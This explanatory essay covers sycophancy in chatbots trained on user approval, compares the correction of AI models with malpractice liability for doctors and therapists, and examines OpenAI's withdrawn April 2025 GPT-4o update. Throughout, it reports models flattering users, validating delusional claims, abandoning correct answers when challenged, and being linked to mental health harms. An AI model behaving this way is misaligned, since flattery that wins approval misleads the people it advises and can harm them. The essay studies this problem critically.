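# Late correction by developers of AI trained on user approval

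## How approval trains a chatbot and why later harm reaches only its developer

Companies like OpenAI and Meta have trained chatbots partly on signs that people like the replies, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice of one answer over another. These signs arrive within seconds. If a pleasing reply was bad advice, the damage may take weeks or months to show, and by then the program that gave the advice has no way to register it. Any correction comes slowly, after a user complains or a family sues and the company withdraws or retrains the model. Doctors, therapists and financial advisers, by contrast, can personally lose money, a license or their reputation over advice that turns out badly. Whether correction through the company can substitute for those personal losses depends first on how the training works.

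### From predicting text to earning a score

A developer first trains a large language model, the program behind a chatbot, to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. The resulting base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so the developer then uses supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, the developer gives the model prompts paired with good replies, written by people or earlier models, and adjusts the parameters until its own replies resemble them.

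The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the developer's software scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely and replies like the lower-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this sequence for ChatGPT. Such a score is called a reward signal, and a developer normally combines several. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's final behavior.

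A developer need not train a chatbot on user approval. For mathematics and code, it can score replies by rule, either matching the answer to the correct one or running the program. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its R1 model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company also trained a scoring model for general helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies, which it produced by prompting one of its earlier models. It trained a second scoring model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with replies labeled safe or unsafe.

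When developers do train on approval, they use an approval signal, which is a user's immediate reaction to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, list several possible signals, including thumbs up or down, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user continues the conversation. Working at Meta, they chose a heart reaction, which users gave to roughly one message in a thousand, and trained a model to predict which replies would receive one. A developer can use such a model to score any number of new replies for likely approval without waiting for users to react.

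Approval-driven behavior is any behavior a model learns because it raises approval signals, whether or not it serves the user. Some of it is merely odd, as when the version of Meta's model trained most heavily on approval began saying goodbye too often because users tend to react to farewells with hearts.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is narrower and more harmful. It means flattering, agreeing with or validating a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, in which the model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or resistance. Confirming a correct claim is therefore not sycophancy.

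Suppose a user wants to leave a job and open a café. The user has $30,000 in savings, the rent is $5,000 a month, and the plan assumes the café will be full from the first week. A polite reply thanks the user for the details and points out that the rent alone would use up the savings in six months. An encouraging reply might praise the location and the menu, if they deserve it, and then say that the budget needs a reserve before the user signs a lease. A sycophantic reply calls the plan inspired and tells the user to trust their instincts. One way to tell these replies apart is to imagine the plan with different numbers, which would change the first two replies but not the third.

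Warmth can go wrong in the same way. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a lonely user. The recommended reply offers sympathy and asks what would help. In the reply that breaks the rule, the model says it wishes it could hold the user and declares how happy their talks make it. OpenAI also asks in the same document for a model that will "respectfully disagree".

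Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has measured a similar distinction. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company describes an automatic classifier that checked conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The classifier assessed whether the model was willing to push back and hold a position when challenged, and whether its praise was proportionate to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A developer cannot score replies on either subject by rule, and it may take a long time to become clear that an answer was bad.

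### A candid reply against a flattering one

Take two replies to the café question and score each from 0 to 1 on two signals. The main reward covers accuracy and usefulness, and the other signal is predicted approval. The candid reply gets 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on approval. The flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9. Let $w$ be the share of the total weight that approval carries, which leaves $1-w$ for the main reward:

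- candid: $0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w$
- flattering: $0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w$

The flattering reply scores higher when $0.5 + 0.4w > 0.8 - 0.4w$, or when $w$ exceeds 0.375. For the same user and the same two replies, the candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58 when approval is 20% of the weight and loses by 0.60 to 0.70 when it is 50%.

The candid reply leads by 0.3 on the main reward and the flattering one leads by 0.5 on approval, so the threshold is $0.3/(0.3+0.5) = 0.375$, or 37.5%. It therefore depends on how well the main reward detects what is wrong with flattery. If the main reward detects little and the candid reply leads by only 0.1, flattery wins once approval has about 17% of the total weight. A developer can also cross the threshold without deciding to value accuracy less, because the weights are relative. An approval signal added at 0.6 times the weight of an unchanged main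 reward makes up 37.5% of the total. OpenAI gave roughly this explanation for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, saying that a new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, together with other changes, had weakened the primary reward.

Training does not simply keep the winner and throw the loser away. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the standard formula for the ideal result of this kind of training:

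$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a possible reply, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors replies with higher rewards. The new probability of a reply is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the model was equally likely to give either café reply and $\beta$ is 10. With approval at half the weight, the flattering reply's reward is 0.1 higher, and its probability rises from 50% to about 73%. With approval at 20% of the weight, its probability falls to about 20%. The formula also implies that optimization can amplify a tendency but cannot create one, because if the earlier model never flattered, the probability of flattery would stay at zero.

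Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed three collections of human judgments between replies and found only a weak general preference for agreement. In the collection with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Results varied more between collections when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. On such claims, agreeable replies led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two replies, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy may arise when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, although the collections also differ in other ways.

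A stronger objection comes from measuring models at each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured three open models with three sycophancy tests. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) found two behaviors with separate origins. Base models already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every later version.

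These models had eight billion parameters or fewer, and the preference stage that Yang and colleagues examined used fixed pairs of better and worse replies, so the setup differs considerably from a commercial chatbot trained on a stream of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The results make it unlikely that a developer could remove sycophancy just by deleting the approval signal, though they don't show that approval is harmless when it is weighted heavily. When harm appears late, it makes little difference which training stage is at fault, because the text, the example replies and the ratings all exist before the harm does.

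### Why a late harm does not correct the model

In the café example, the user receives the flattering reply in January, gives it a thumbs-up and signs the lease. The café closes in September, and the user's savings are gone.

The reward $r$ in the formula depends only on the conversation and the reply, so it leaves out anything that happens afterward. Many of the replies a model writes during training never reach a customer. The model answers a stored prompt, a scoring program grades the answer, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters. Nobody acts on the advice in these replies, so scoring them later would not reveal any consequences.

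The released model also keeps the same parameters for every user between updates, even if cafés close in the meantime. OpenAI describes its changes to GPT-4o as separate releases, with five major updates in roughly the first year, each involving new training and a round of tests. A developer could update more often, perhaps even training on live traffic every day. The model would then learn from thumbs-up ratings sooner, but still not from the café closures.

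The closure can count only if somebody connects it to the reply, and ordinarily nobody does. The bankruptcy isn't recorded in the January conversation. The user may have stopped using the chatbot, or may blame the landlord and be partly right. Even a user who does blame the chatbot may have had dozens of conversations about the plan and be unable to tell which one tipped the decision. Han and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem, in which signals are much harder to model if they are very long-term or have no clear tie to particular replies. Meanwhile, the January thumbs-up may still be in the developer's data, and the reply can count as a success in the next update.

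The process has two loops that run at very different speeds. In the fast training loop, software scores replies and training adjusts the model to score higher. In the slow outer loop, the developer learns of harm that occurred after release, then changes the model or the product. The outer loop is driven by late signals, meaning evidence of harm that appears after the conversation that contributed to it, such as a complaint, an incident report or a lawsuit. Only the developer can turn a late signal into a change for all users, because only the developer can reweight the rewards, write new example replies or add a test that a model must pass before release. A court or a regulator can press for such a change, but the developer has to make it.

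The lag is the time between a harm and a given response to it, so a lag figure means little unless both end points are stated. If the café closes in September, the owner complains in November, and a corrected model appears the following March, the lag is two months to the complaint and six months to the corrected model. Neither lag includes the eight months between the advice and the closure, but those months matter because the model keeps giving similar advice to other people during them.

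Measuring approval over a longer period may not solve these problems. According to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats return as a sign of usefulness. It often is, but people also return to whatever flatters them. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* quotes a 2026 study in *Science* whose participants found sycophantic replies more trustworthy and said they were more likely to go back for similar questions. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. If return visits rise and fall with approval, they are a slower measure of the same thing and a poor check on it.

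### The user who comes back

The distinction seems not to hold when the café owner opens the chatbot again in October and writes that its advice failed. Late news of the harm then reaches the model without going through the developer.

The message is now part of $x$ for that conversation, so the model's next reply can take the failure into account, help with the debts and examine the next plan more carefully. If the product has a memory feature, which stores facts about a user and adds them to later conversations, the failure may affect the model's replies to this user for months. But the model's parameters stay the same, and other users' conversations are unaffected. Someone else who asks about a café that same afternoon gets an answer from the model as it was in January, unless the developer has released an update since then.

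Even when the user returns, the correction is unreliable. Yao and colleagues found that when a user objects and names an alternative answer, most models that have been through the later training stages give up firmly held answers as readily as loosely held ones. Their tests used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from life advice, but the result suggests that a model might well apologize whether or not its advice had been bad. Memory can also increase inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised it by almost seven percentage points.

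The October message is still a late signal under the definition because it is evidence of harm that appeared after the January conversation. It enters the outer loop only if the developer finds it, either through an employee who reads it or through software built to search for such messages. If the user gives the apology a thumbs-up, the training loop records approval of the apology rather than evidence of harm. The developer's data then hold two approved replies, the flattery from January and the apology from October.

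## What professionals stand to lose, and what those losses achieve

Suppose the café owner had taken the same plan to a human financial adviser, who called it inspired. After the café closed, the owner could demand an explanation, complain to a regulator, hire a lawyer or tell friends to avoid the adviser. The adviser could suffer a loss from any of these, and that loss is a personal consequence because it falls on the individual who gave the advice.

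In medicine and psychotherapy, a patient can bring a malpractice claim, which seeks money for an injury allegedly caused by negligence, meaning care below the standard of a competent colleague. In many American states, a therapist can also face a claim for failing to warn someone whom a client has threatened. A licensing board can reprimand professionals, restrict their practice or take away their licenses. Patients with less serious grievances may complain to the professional's employer or to a regulator, according to the literature review *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*. Clients can also leave, and colleagues can stop referring new ones. A professional's reputation may stay damaged even after they win a claim, and they may feel guilty even if nobody brings one.

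### The five functions

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, list three aims of malpractice law: to compensate injured patients, to do justice between the person who caused the harm and the person who suffered it, and to deter negligence. In an editorial published alongside their review, Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, add that a lawsuit can give patients a voice and uncover why an injury happened. If license discipline, reputation and conscience are included, personal consequences have five functions:

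- Restraint beforehand: the prospect of a loss makes a professional more careful. A surgeon counts the sponges a second time because leaving one inside a patient would almost certainly lead to a claim.
- Learning: a bad outcome changes what the professional does next. A psychiatrist whose patient reacted badly to a combination of drugs checks for that combination from then on.
- Removal of the unfit: people who keep causing harm lose the power to do so. A licensing board takes away the license of a therapist who has exploited several clients.
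- Compensation: the person harmed receives money. After a delayed delivery injures a baby, the parents receive a payment toward lifelong care.
- Answerability: the professional has to explain themselves to the person harmed. A doctor who overlooked a tumor on a scan sits down with the patient and goes through how it happened.

Restraint, learning and removal protect future patients, while compensation and answerability serve the person already harmed. These aims can conflict. For example, malpractice insurance makes compensation more reliable, since the patient no longer depends on the doctor's savings, but it weakens restraint because the doctor no longer bears the full cost.

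### Few negligent injuries lead to a claim

The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured how often negligence harms patients and how often those patients seek compensation. Its researchers reviewed about 30,000 records from 1984 at 51 hospitals in New York State, looking for adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care. *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients* reports that adverse events occurred in 3.7% of hospitalizations and that 27.6% of those events were due to negligence, or about one negligent injury for every hundred hospital stays.

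Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, then matched the patients' records with malpractice claims from across the state. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that 1.53% of such patients file a claim, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%. Eight claims are too few for a precise estimate, but even at the upper end of the interval, about 97 in 100 negligently injured patients never file.

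Across the state, the team estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and counted 3,570 claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries. This ratio overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because most claims in the sample concerned events the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries. Some careful doctors therefore faced claims while most negligent ones did not. This matters for restraint because, as Sage and Underhill argue, liability improves behavior only if doctors believe good care keeps them out of court.

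The legal process seems to do better once a claim exists. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. The reviewers attributed 63% of the injuries to medical error. Patients received money in 73% of the claims that involved an error and in 28% of those that involved an injury but no error. The process separated stronger claims from weaker ones, although one claim in six involved an error and brought the patient nothing. The reviewers could see how each case had ended, which may have influenced their judgment. Second reviewers checked a sample of the files and agreed only moderately with the first about whether there had been an error.

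The same claims show how slow and expensive the process is. On average, claims were filed two years after the injury and closed five years after it. One in three took six years or more. If patients' lawyers took the usual 35% of each payment, as the study assumed, only a little more than half of the money spent on these claims reached patients.

Together, the two studies suggest that out of 1,000 negligent injuries, about 15 lead to a claim and about 11 to a payment, typically after several years. The estimate combines data from different places and periods, and the share of claims that succeed might differ if more patients filed. Even so, the other 989 patients seem very unlikely to be compensated through this route.

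Doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves. Engstrom points out in *Big Data and Deterrence* (Jotwell, 2015) that malpractice insurance is widespread and that a doctor's own claims record doesn't usually affect the premium. But Courtemanche and Garuccio note in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026) that a lawsuit still takes up insured doctors' time, causes them stress and damages their reputation. They cite a survey from 2016 to 2022 in which 31% of physicians had faced a malpractice suit during their careers. Over 70% of those suits ended without a payment.

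A claim also may not get the patient an explanation. It can force a hospital to hand over documents that show what happened, but only 15% of the claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed ended in a verdict, so most closed without a court deciding whether the doctor was at fault. The threat of a claim can also discourage openness. According to Sage and Underhill, many physicians regard a claim as something close to a criminal accusation and become less willing to talk about what went wrong. A patient who mainly wants to know why an operation failed may therefore learn less after hiring a lawyer than before.

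### Doctors with repeated claims

Malpractice claims could also help identify doctors who should not be practicing. In *Prevalence and characteristics of physicians prone to malpractice claims*, Studdert, Bismark, Mello and colleagues (2016) analyzed ten years of claims from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments. They found that 1% of physicians accounted for 32% of paid claims.

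This figure is partly due to chance. Most doctors have no paid claims in a decade, so a small group will account for a large share of the total. The data contain 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 physicians, which means at least three-quarters of the physicians with any paid claim had exactly one.

Better evidence comes from doctors who already had paid claims. Physicians with two had almost twice the risk of another, according to a summary in The Hospitalist, a medical magazine. Risk also varied by specialty, and neurosurgeons had about double the risk of internal medicine physicians. A neurosurgeon with three paid claims might therefore be careless, or might be a capable surgeon who takes on dangerous operations. Studdert suggested in Stanford Health Policy's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* that it may be possible to identify high-risk physicians early.

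Even a reliable warning from claims would come late. An average of five years passes between an injury and the closure of the claim, so a doctor may treat hundreds of patients between an error and the payment for it. The second payment may concern an operation performed before the first payment, so that the doctor had no chance to learn from the first claim. A licensing board can act sooner, but only if someone such as a colleague or a patient reports the problem. Paid claims also don't identify negligent doctors whose patients never filed.

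### Whether liability makes care safer

Even a small risk of a claim could be useful if it made doctors more careful with every patient. Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, published between 1990 and 2019, that examined whether care was better where clinicians faced more liability. Most found no link. Of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found none, as did all seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays. Results were more mixed in obstetrics, where 7 of 16 studies found limited evidence of a link, and for other measures such as patient safety and satisfaction, where 5 of 12 found a link in some analyses.

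Many of these studies may have been unable to detect a benefit. In 21 of the 37, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the cost of insurance. Sage and Underhill object that bad care can also increase claims. A hospital with careless surgeons will have more injuries and more claims, so high liability will appear alongside poor care even if the claims make the surgeons more careful than they would otherwise be.

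Changes in the law offer a way around this problem. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped noneconomic damages, which compensate patients for harms such as pain and suffering. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared the change in patient safety in these states with the change in 26 states that adopted no new cap in that period. If injuries rose by 10% in the states with new caps and by 4% in the others, the estimated effect of the caps would be an increase of six percentage points.

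They found that preventable adverse events in hospitals became more common after the caps. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, describes a 2020 version of the paper, which used 22 indicators of patient safety and data from 1999 to 2010. Payouts per physician fell by an estimated 31%, and adverse events rose by 16%.

A rise of that size is surprising when most doctors are insured and few injured patients sue. Engstrom made this point about an earlier draft, in which the estimate was 10–15%, and gave other reasons for caution. The indicators came from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries, and another change in health care or regulation in the five states could have caused the rise. The indicators also describe hospitals rather than individual doctors. If the caps led hospitals to spend less on safety, the result supports liability for institutions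 more than it supports personal consequences.

Researchers disagree about how much weight this study deserves. Needleman, who was arguing for a change to California's cap, considers it the best available evidence. He says Mello and colleagues overemphasized the lack of statistical significance. A small study can miss a real effect, and in his reading all but one of the studies of legal reforms were consistent with worse care when liability fell. But this is a weak test, because an imprecise estimate can be consistent with harm, no effect and improvement at once.

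Courtemanche and Garuccio review a larger body of research and reach the opposite conclusion. They find that caps on noneconomic damages mostly did not worsen patients' outcomes. For example, deaths from heart disease and deaths after hospitalization did not detectably change. The exceptions they report include Zabinski and Black's result and a 2012 study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. A hospital association funded their review, which has not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge that a study may find no effect just because it was too imprecise to detect one.

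Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal harm but no rise in deaths, and safety declined gradually. A study that counted deaths in the first year or two after a cap would probably find nothing even if they are right. But measurement doesn't explain every conflict. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, also used measures based on the federal safety indicators and found no evidence that care got worse after caps. It seems reasonable to conclude that weaker liability can make hospitals somewhat less safe, but the 16% figure, from five states, is too uncertain to apply to other settings.

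None of these studies tested what happens when professionals have nothing to lose. A cap reduces what a patient can win, but the patient can still sue, a board can still take the doctor's license, and colleagues can still stop sending referrals. Some doctors may not notice the cap, because doctors often know little about their state's law and get their ideas about lawsuits from rumors and anecdotes. Their fear of being sued may then be strong but not closely related to how they practice.

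That fear can also make care worse by encouraging defensive medicine, which means ordering tests or treatments, or avoiding risky patients, mainly to escape blame. Courtemanche and Garuccio infer that doctors did practice defensive medicine because, outside diagnostics and obstetrics, caps tended to reduce the amount of treatment without a clear loss of quality. Something similar could happen in psychotherapy if therapists turned away people at high risk of suicide. Each therapist would be safer from a claim, but the people most in need of help would have fewer places to go.

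### What remains when formal sanctions are weak

Active-duty patients at American military hospitals cannot sue for malpractice, so their treatment comes closer to showing how doctors behave without the threat of a lawsuit. In two studies that Courtemanche and Garuccio describe, Frakes and Gruber found that this immunity reduced diagnostic testing and inpatient spending, but they found no evidence that it affected the birth outcomes they examined. If fear of lawsuits were the main reason doctors take care, we would expect the immunity to have led to more harm to mothers and babies. But military doctors still have superiors, licenses and reputations, so the comparison removes only one personal consequence.

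Some of the remaining protection comes before professionals treat anyone alone. Doctors and therapists must study, pass examinations and practice under supervision. These requirements keep some unsuitable people out and teach the others what good care looks like. A supervisor might notice, for example, that a trainee therapist agrees with everything a client says, and correct the habit before it does much damage. This protection does not depend on what the professional could later lose, so it should not be counted as an effect of personal consequences.

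The law can also support professional standards by describing them. Frakes and Jena found that care may improve when a state raises the clinical standard it expects doctors to meet. They did not find that care got worse when a state lowered its standard. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement appeared in areas where quality had been low. Care may have improved because doctors could learn from the new standard what to do differently, whereas they could learn from a change in the size of an award only how expensive a mistake could be. Doctors who had adopted better habits would have had little reason to abandon them when the legal standard fell.

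Sage and Underhill write that physicians have several motives that have little to do with the law, such as caring about their patients, enjoying being good at their work and valuing their reputations. They warn that financial threats can crowd out these motives, and that blame and shame make people less open about mistakes, a concern that also underlies no-blame reporting in aviation. Their argument is plausible, but it comes from an editorial and does not measure how much care each motive produces. The studies of claims and caps cannot show this either, because a conscientious doctor and one who strongly fears lawsuits may keep equally good records and order the same follow-up tests.

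Professionals also often have to face the person they advised. A therapist might encourage a client to confront her father about her childhood. If the conversation goes badly and the client says so at the next session, the therapist learns of the harm within a week, whereas a medical injury claim is filed an average of two years after the injury. The therapist can ask what happened, apologize if the advice was poor and be more cautious with the next client. The therapist can therefore learn from the outcome and answer for the advice without involving a lawyer or a licensing board.

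Professionals learn about their mistakes much less reliably when the relationship with the client ends. A client who feels that therapy made things worse may stop coming, and the therapist may assume that the client no longer needs help. A doctor in an emergency department may never see a patient again. Human advisers, too, can therefore take a client's silence as a sign that their help worked, and they can be tempted to please a client who pays by the hour.

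A chatbot that gives personal advice is more like a psychotherapist than a surgeon, and formal sanctions may well be weakest in psychotherapy. Psychiatrists were among the doctors whom patients sued least in one national insurer's data from 1991 to 2005, according to ABA Journal's *Most Physicians Will Be Sued for Medical Malpractice, Though Payouts Are Few*. Only 4% of the claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed in 2006 concerned psychological or emotional injury, though their sample covered surgery, obstetrics, diagnosis and medication, so it would have included few claims about therapy. But harm from talk is often hard to prove, since a ruined marriage, for example, usually has several causes besides a therapist's advice.

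In hospitals, personal consequences can also fall on the wrong person. Decades of research have traced medical errors more to how organizations work than to one person's carelessness, and most American physicians now work for hospitals or large groups. If a nurse gives the wrong dose because two drugs have nearly identical labels, punishing the nurse will not prevent the next mistake, but changing the labels might. For this reason, Mello and colleagues, like Sage and Underhill, support holding hospitals primarily responsible for malpractice that happens there. They also favor programs in which hospitals respond promptly to injured patients and use what they learn to improve safety.

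Correction through an AI developer should therefore be compared with this patchy and often slow system, rather than with an ideal in which every adviser is quickly penalized for bad advice. The malpractice system leaves most people with negligent injuries uncompensated, and a developer that took six months to correct a model after a harm would have acted well before the average malpractice claim closes. But a therapist who hears the next week that their advice went wrong can change course sooner than either the developer or the malpractice system, without waiting for anyone to file a complaint.

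## The April 2025 GPT-4o update, its withdrawal and what followed

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it about four days later. A therapist who sees a client once a week might take longer than that to hear that their advice went wrong. OpenAI published two accounts of its mistake, and journalists later interviewed dozens of its employees, so there is unusual detail about how a developer corrects behavior driven by user approval. That approval also worked against correction when OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o and many users fought to keep it.

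### How the update passed review

The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes in the update, along with better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings are a likely cause, but how much they contributed is unknown, because OpenAI's post gives neither the weights of the signals nor a comparison with a model trained without the ratings.

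Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general conversation. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. Experienced employees talked with the model at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the ratings, preferences and usage of a small group of users given the new version with those of people on the old one.

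None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made their work part of the release process. General tests can easily miss flattery. The sycophantic café reply could score well on a test of tone unless the test's designers had included a bad plan and required the model to point out the problem.

The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the update, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on their judgment alone. It released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

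Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the same decision for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users. Three employees said the team created a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. If the employees are right, the company had a much more precise warning than a feeling that something was off.

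Approval influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a basis for choosing among finished versions. Removing the thumbs-up reward would have ended only the influence on training. Suppose five versions do equally well on every other test but differ slightly, by accident, in how much they flatter. If users enjoy flattery, the most flattering version will tend to win the A/B test, and engineers may then build the next update on it. After several rounds, the model could flatter far more, even if approval was never part of the reward.

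An A/B test is also much better at detecting approval than rare harm. Suppose 10,000 people use each version, and 50% of those using the old one return the next day, compared with 52% of those using the new one. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about 0.7 percentage points. The two-point gain is nearly three times that, so the company can be fairly confident that it is real.

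A test with 10,000 people in each group could miss an increase in a serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in a group of that size. If the new version raised the number by half, we would expect 10 or 11 in the group using it. The difference of three or four people is smaller than its standard error of about four, so nobody could distinguish it from chance. With roughly 110,000 people in each group, the increase would stand out as clearly as the gain in return visits did.

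ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a test of that size was possible in principle. But OpenAI would have had to look for signs of distress and wait long enough for them to appear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

### Four days in April

OpenAI and press reports give the following sequence:

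- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI began releasing the update.
- Friday, April 25: It completed the release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.
- Saturday and Sunday, April 26 and 27: Users posted examples of absurd praise. In one that Fortune described, GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged a person who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. By Sunday, OpenAI considered the problem clear, and late that night it changed the model's instructions.
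- Monday, April 28: OpenAI began a rollback, meaning that it replaced the released version with an earlier one. This took about 24 hours.
- Friday, May 2: OpenAI published its longer account of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI completed the rollback about four days after it completed the release. It could act this quickly because the flattery was crude enough for people to recognize immediately. Some of those people were also hard for OpenAI to ignore. VentureBeat named Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in 2023, and Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, among those warning about flattering chatbots.

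The company was reacting to public dislike of the replies, so it did not have to wait for harm such as a business failing. Dislike is an immediate reaction, like the approval that had favored the update. The test users and the critics were probably different kinds of people, and flattery may also please the person who receives it but look ridiculous to others in a screenshot. Either way, the four-day lag is weak evidence of how long a developer would take to correct advice that people like but that harms them months later.

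### Three different corrections

On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. New instructions can affect replies as soon as they are deployed, but they don't change the model's parameters, so any tendency to flatter users that it learned in training remains. Instructions can still help considerably. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models, found that a simple system-level guardrail lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16.

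The rollback replaced the updated model's parameters with those of an earlier version. This undid the whole update, including any improvements. A rollback is quick because the developer has already trained and tested the older model, but the result can be no better than that model.

Neither change would stop OpenAI from making the same mistake in its next update. For that it needed to change its review process, and it promised to:

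- approve a model's behavior explicitly before each release, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block it even when the A/B test looks good;
- sometimes let volunteers test a model before its general release;
- give more weight to hands-on testing by employees;
- improve its automated tests and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy;
- check more thoroughly whether models follow its written rules;
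- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to block a release based on testers' judgment matters more than its promise of additional tests, because in April it had already received a warning and chosen not to act on it. But the promise is difficult to check from outside, since a blocked release may never become public. The company would also be weighing its own testers' objections against its own sales.

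OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also included plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, change training techniques and let users choose among several default personalities. Experts whom Fortune (2025) consulted thought that small interventions might bring some improvement, but that solving the problem would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

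OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. In its May account, OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Yet some employees had worried about emotionally vulnerable users as early as 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

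### What the rollback restored

The rollback returned users to a version from late March that employees called GG. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

A Wall Street Journal report from February 2026, republished by To Vima, also says the March version remained sycophantic. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OpenAI has called the situations heartbreaking and says it continues to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

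OpenAI had hints of this less obvious problem before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These people were not complaining and would probably have rated their conversations thumbs-up, so a company that waits for users to object will learn little from those who are becoming delusional but enjoy the experience.

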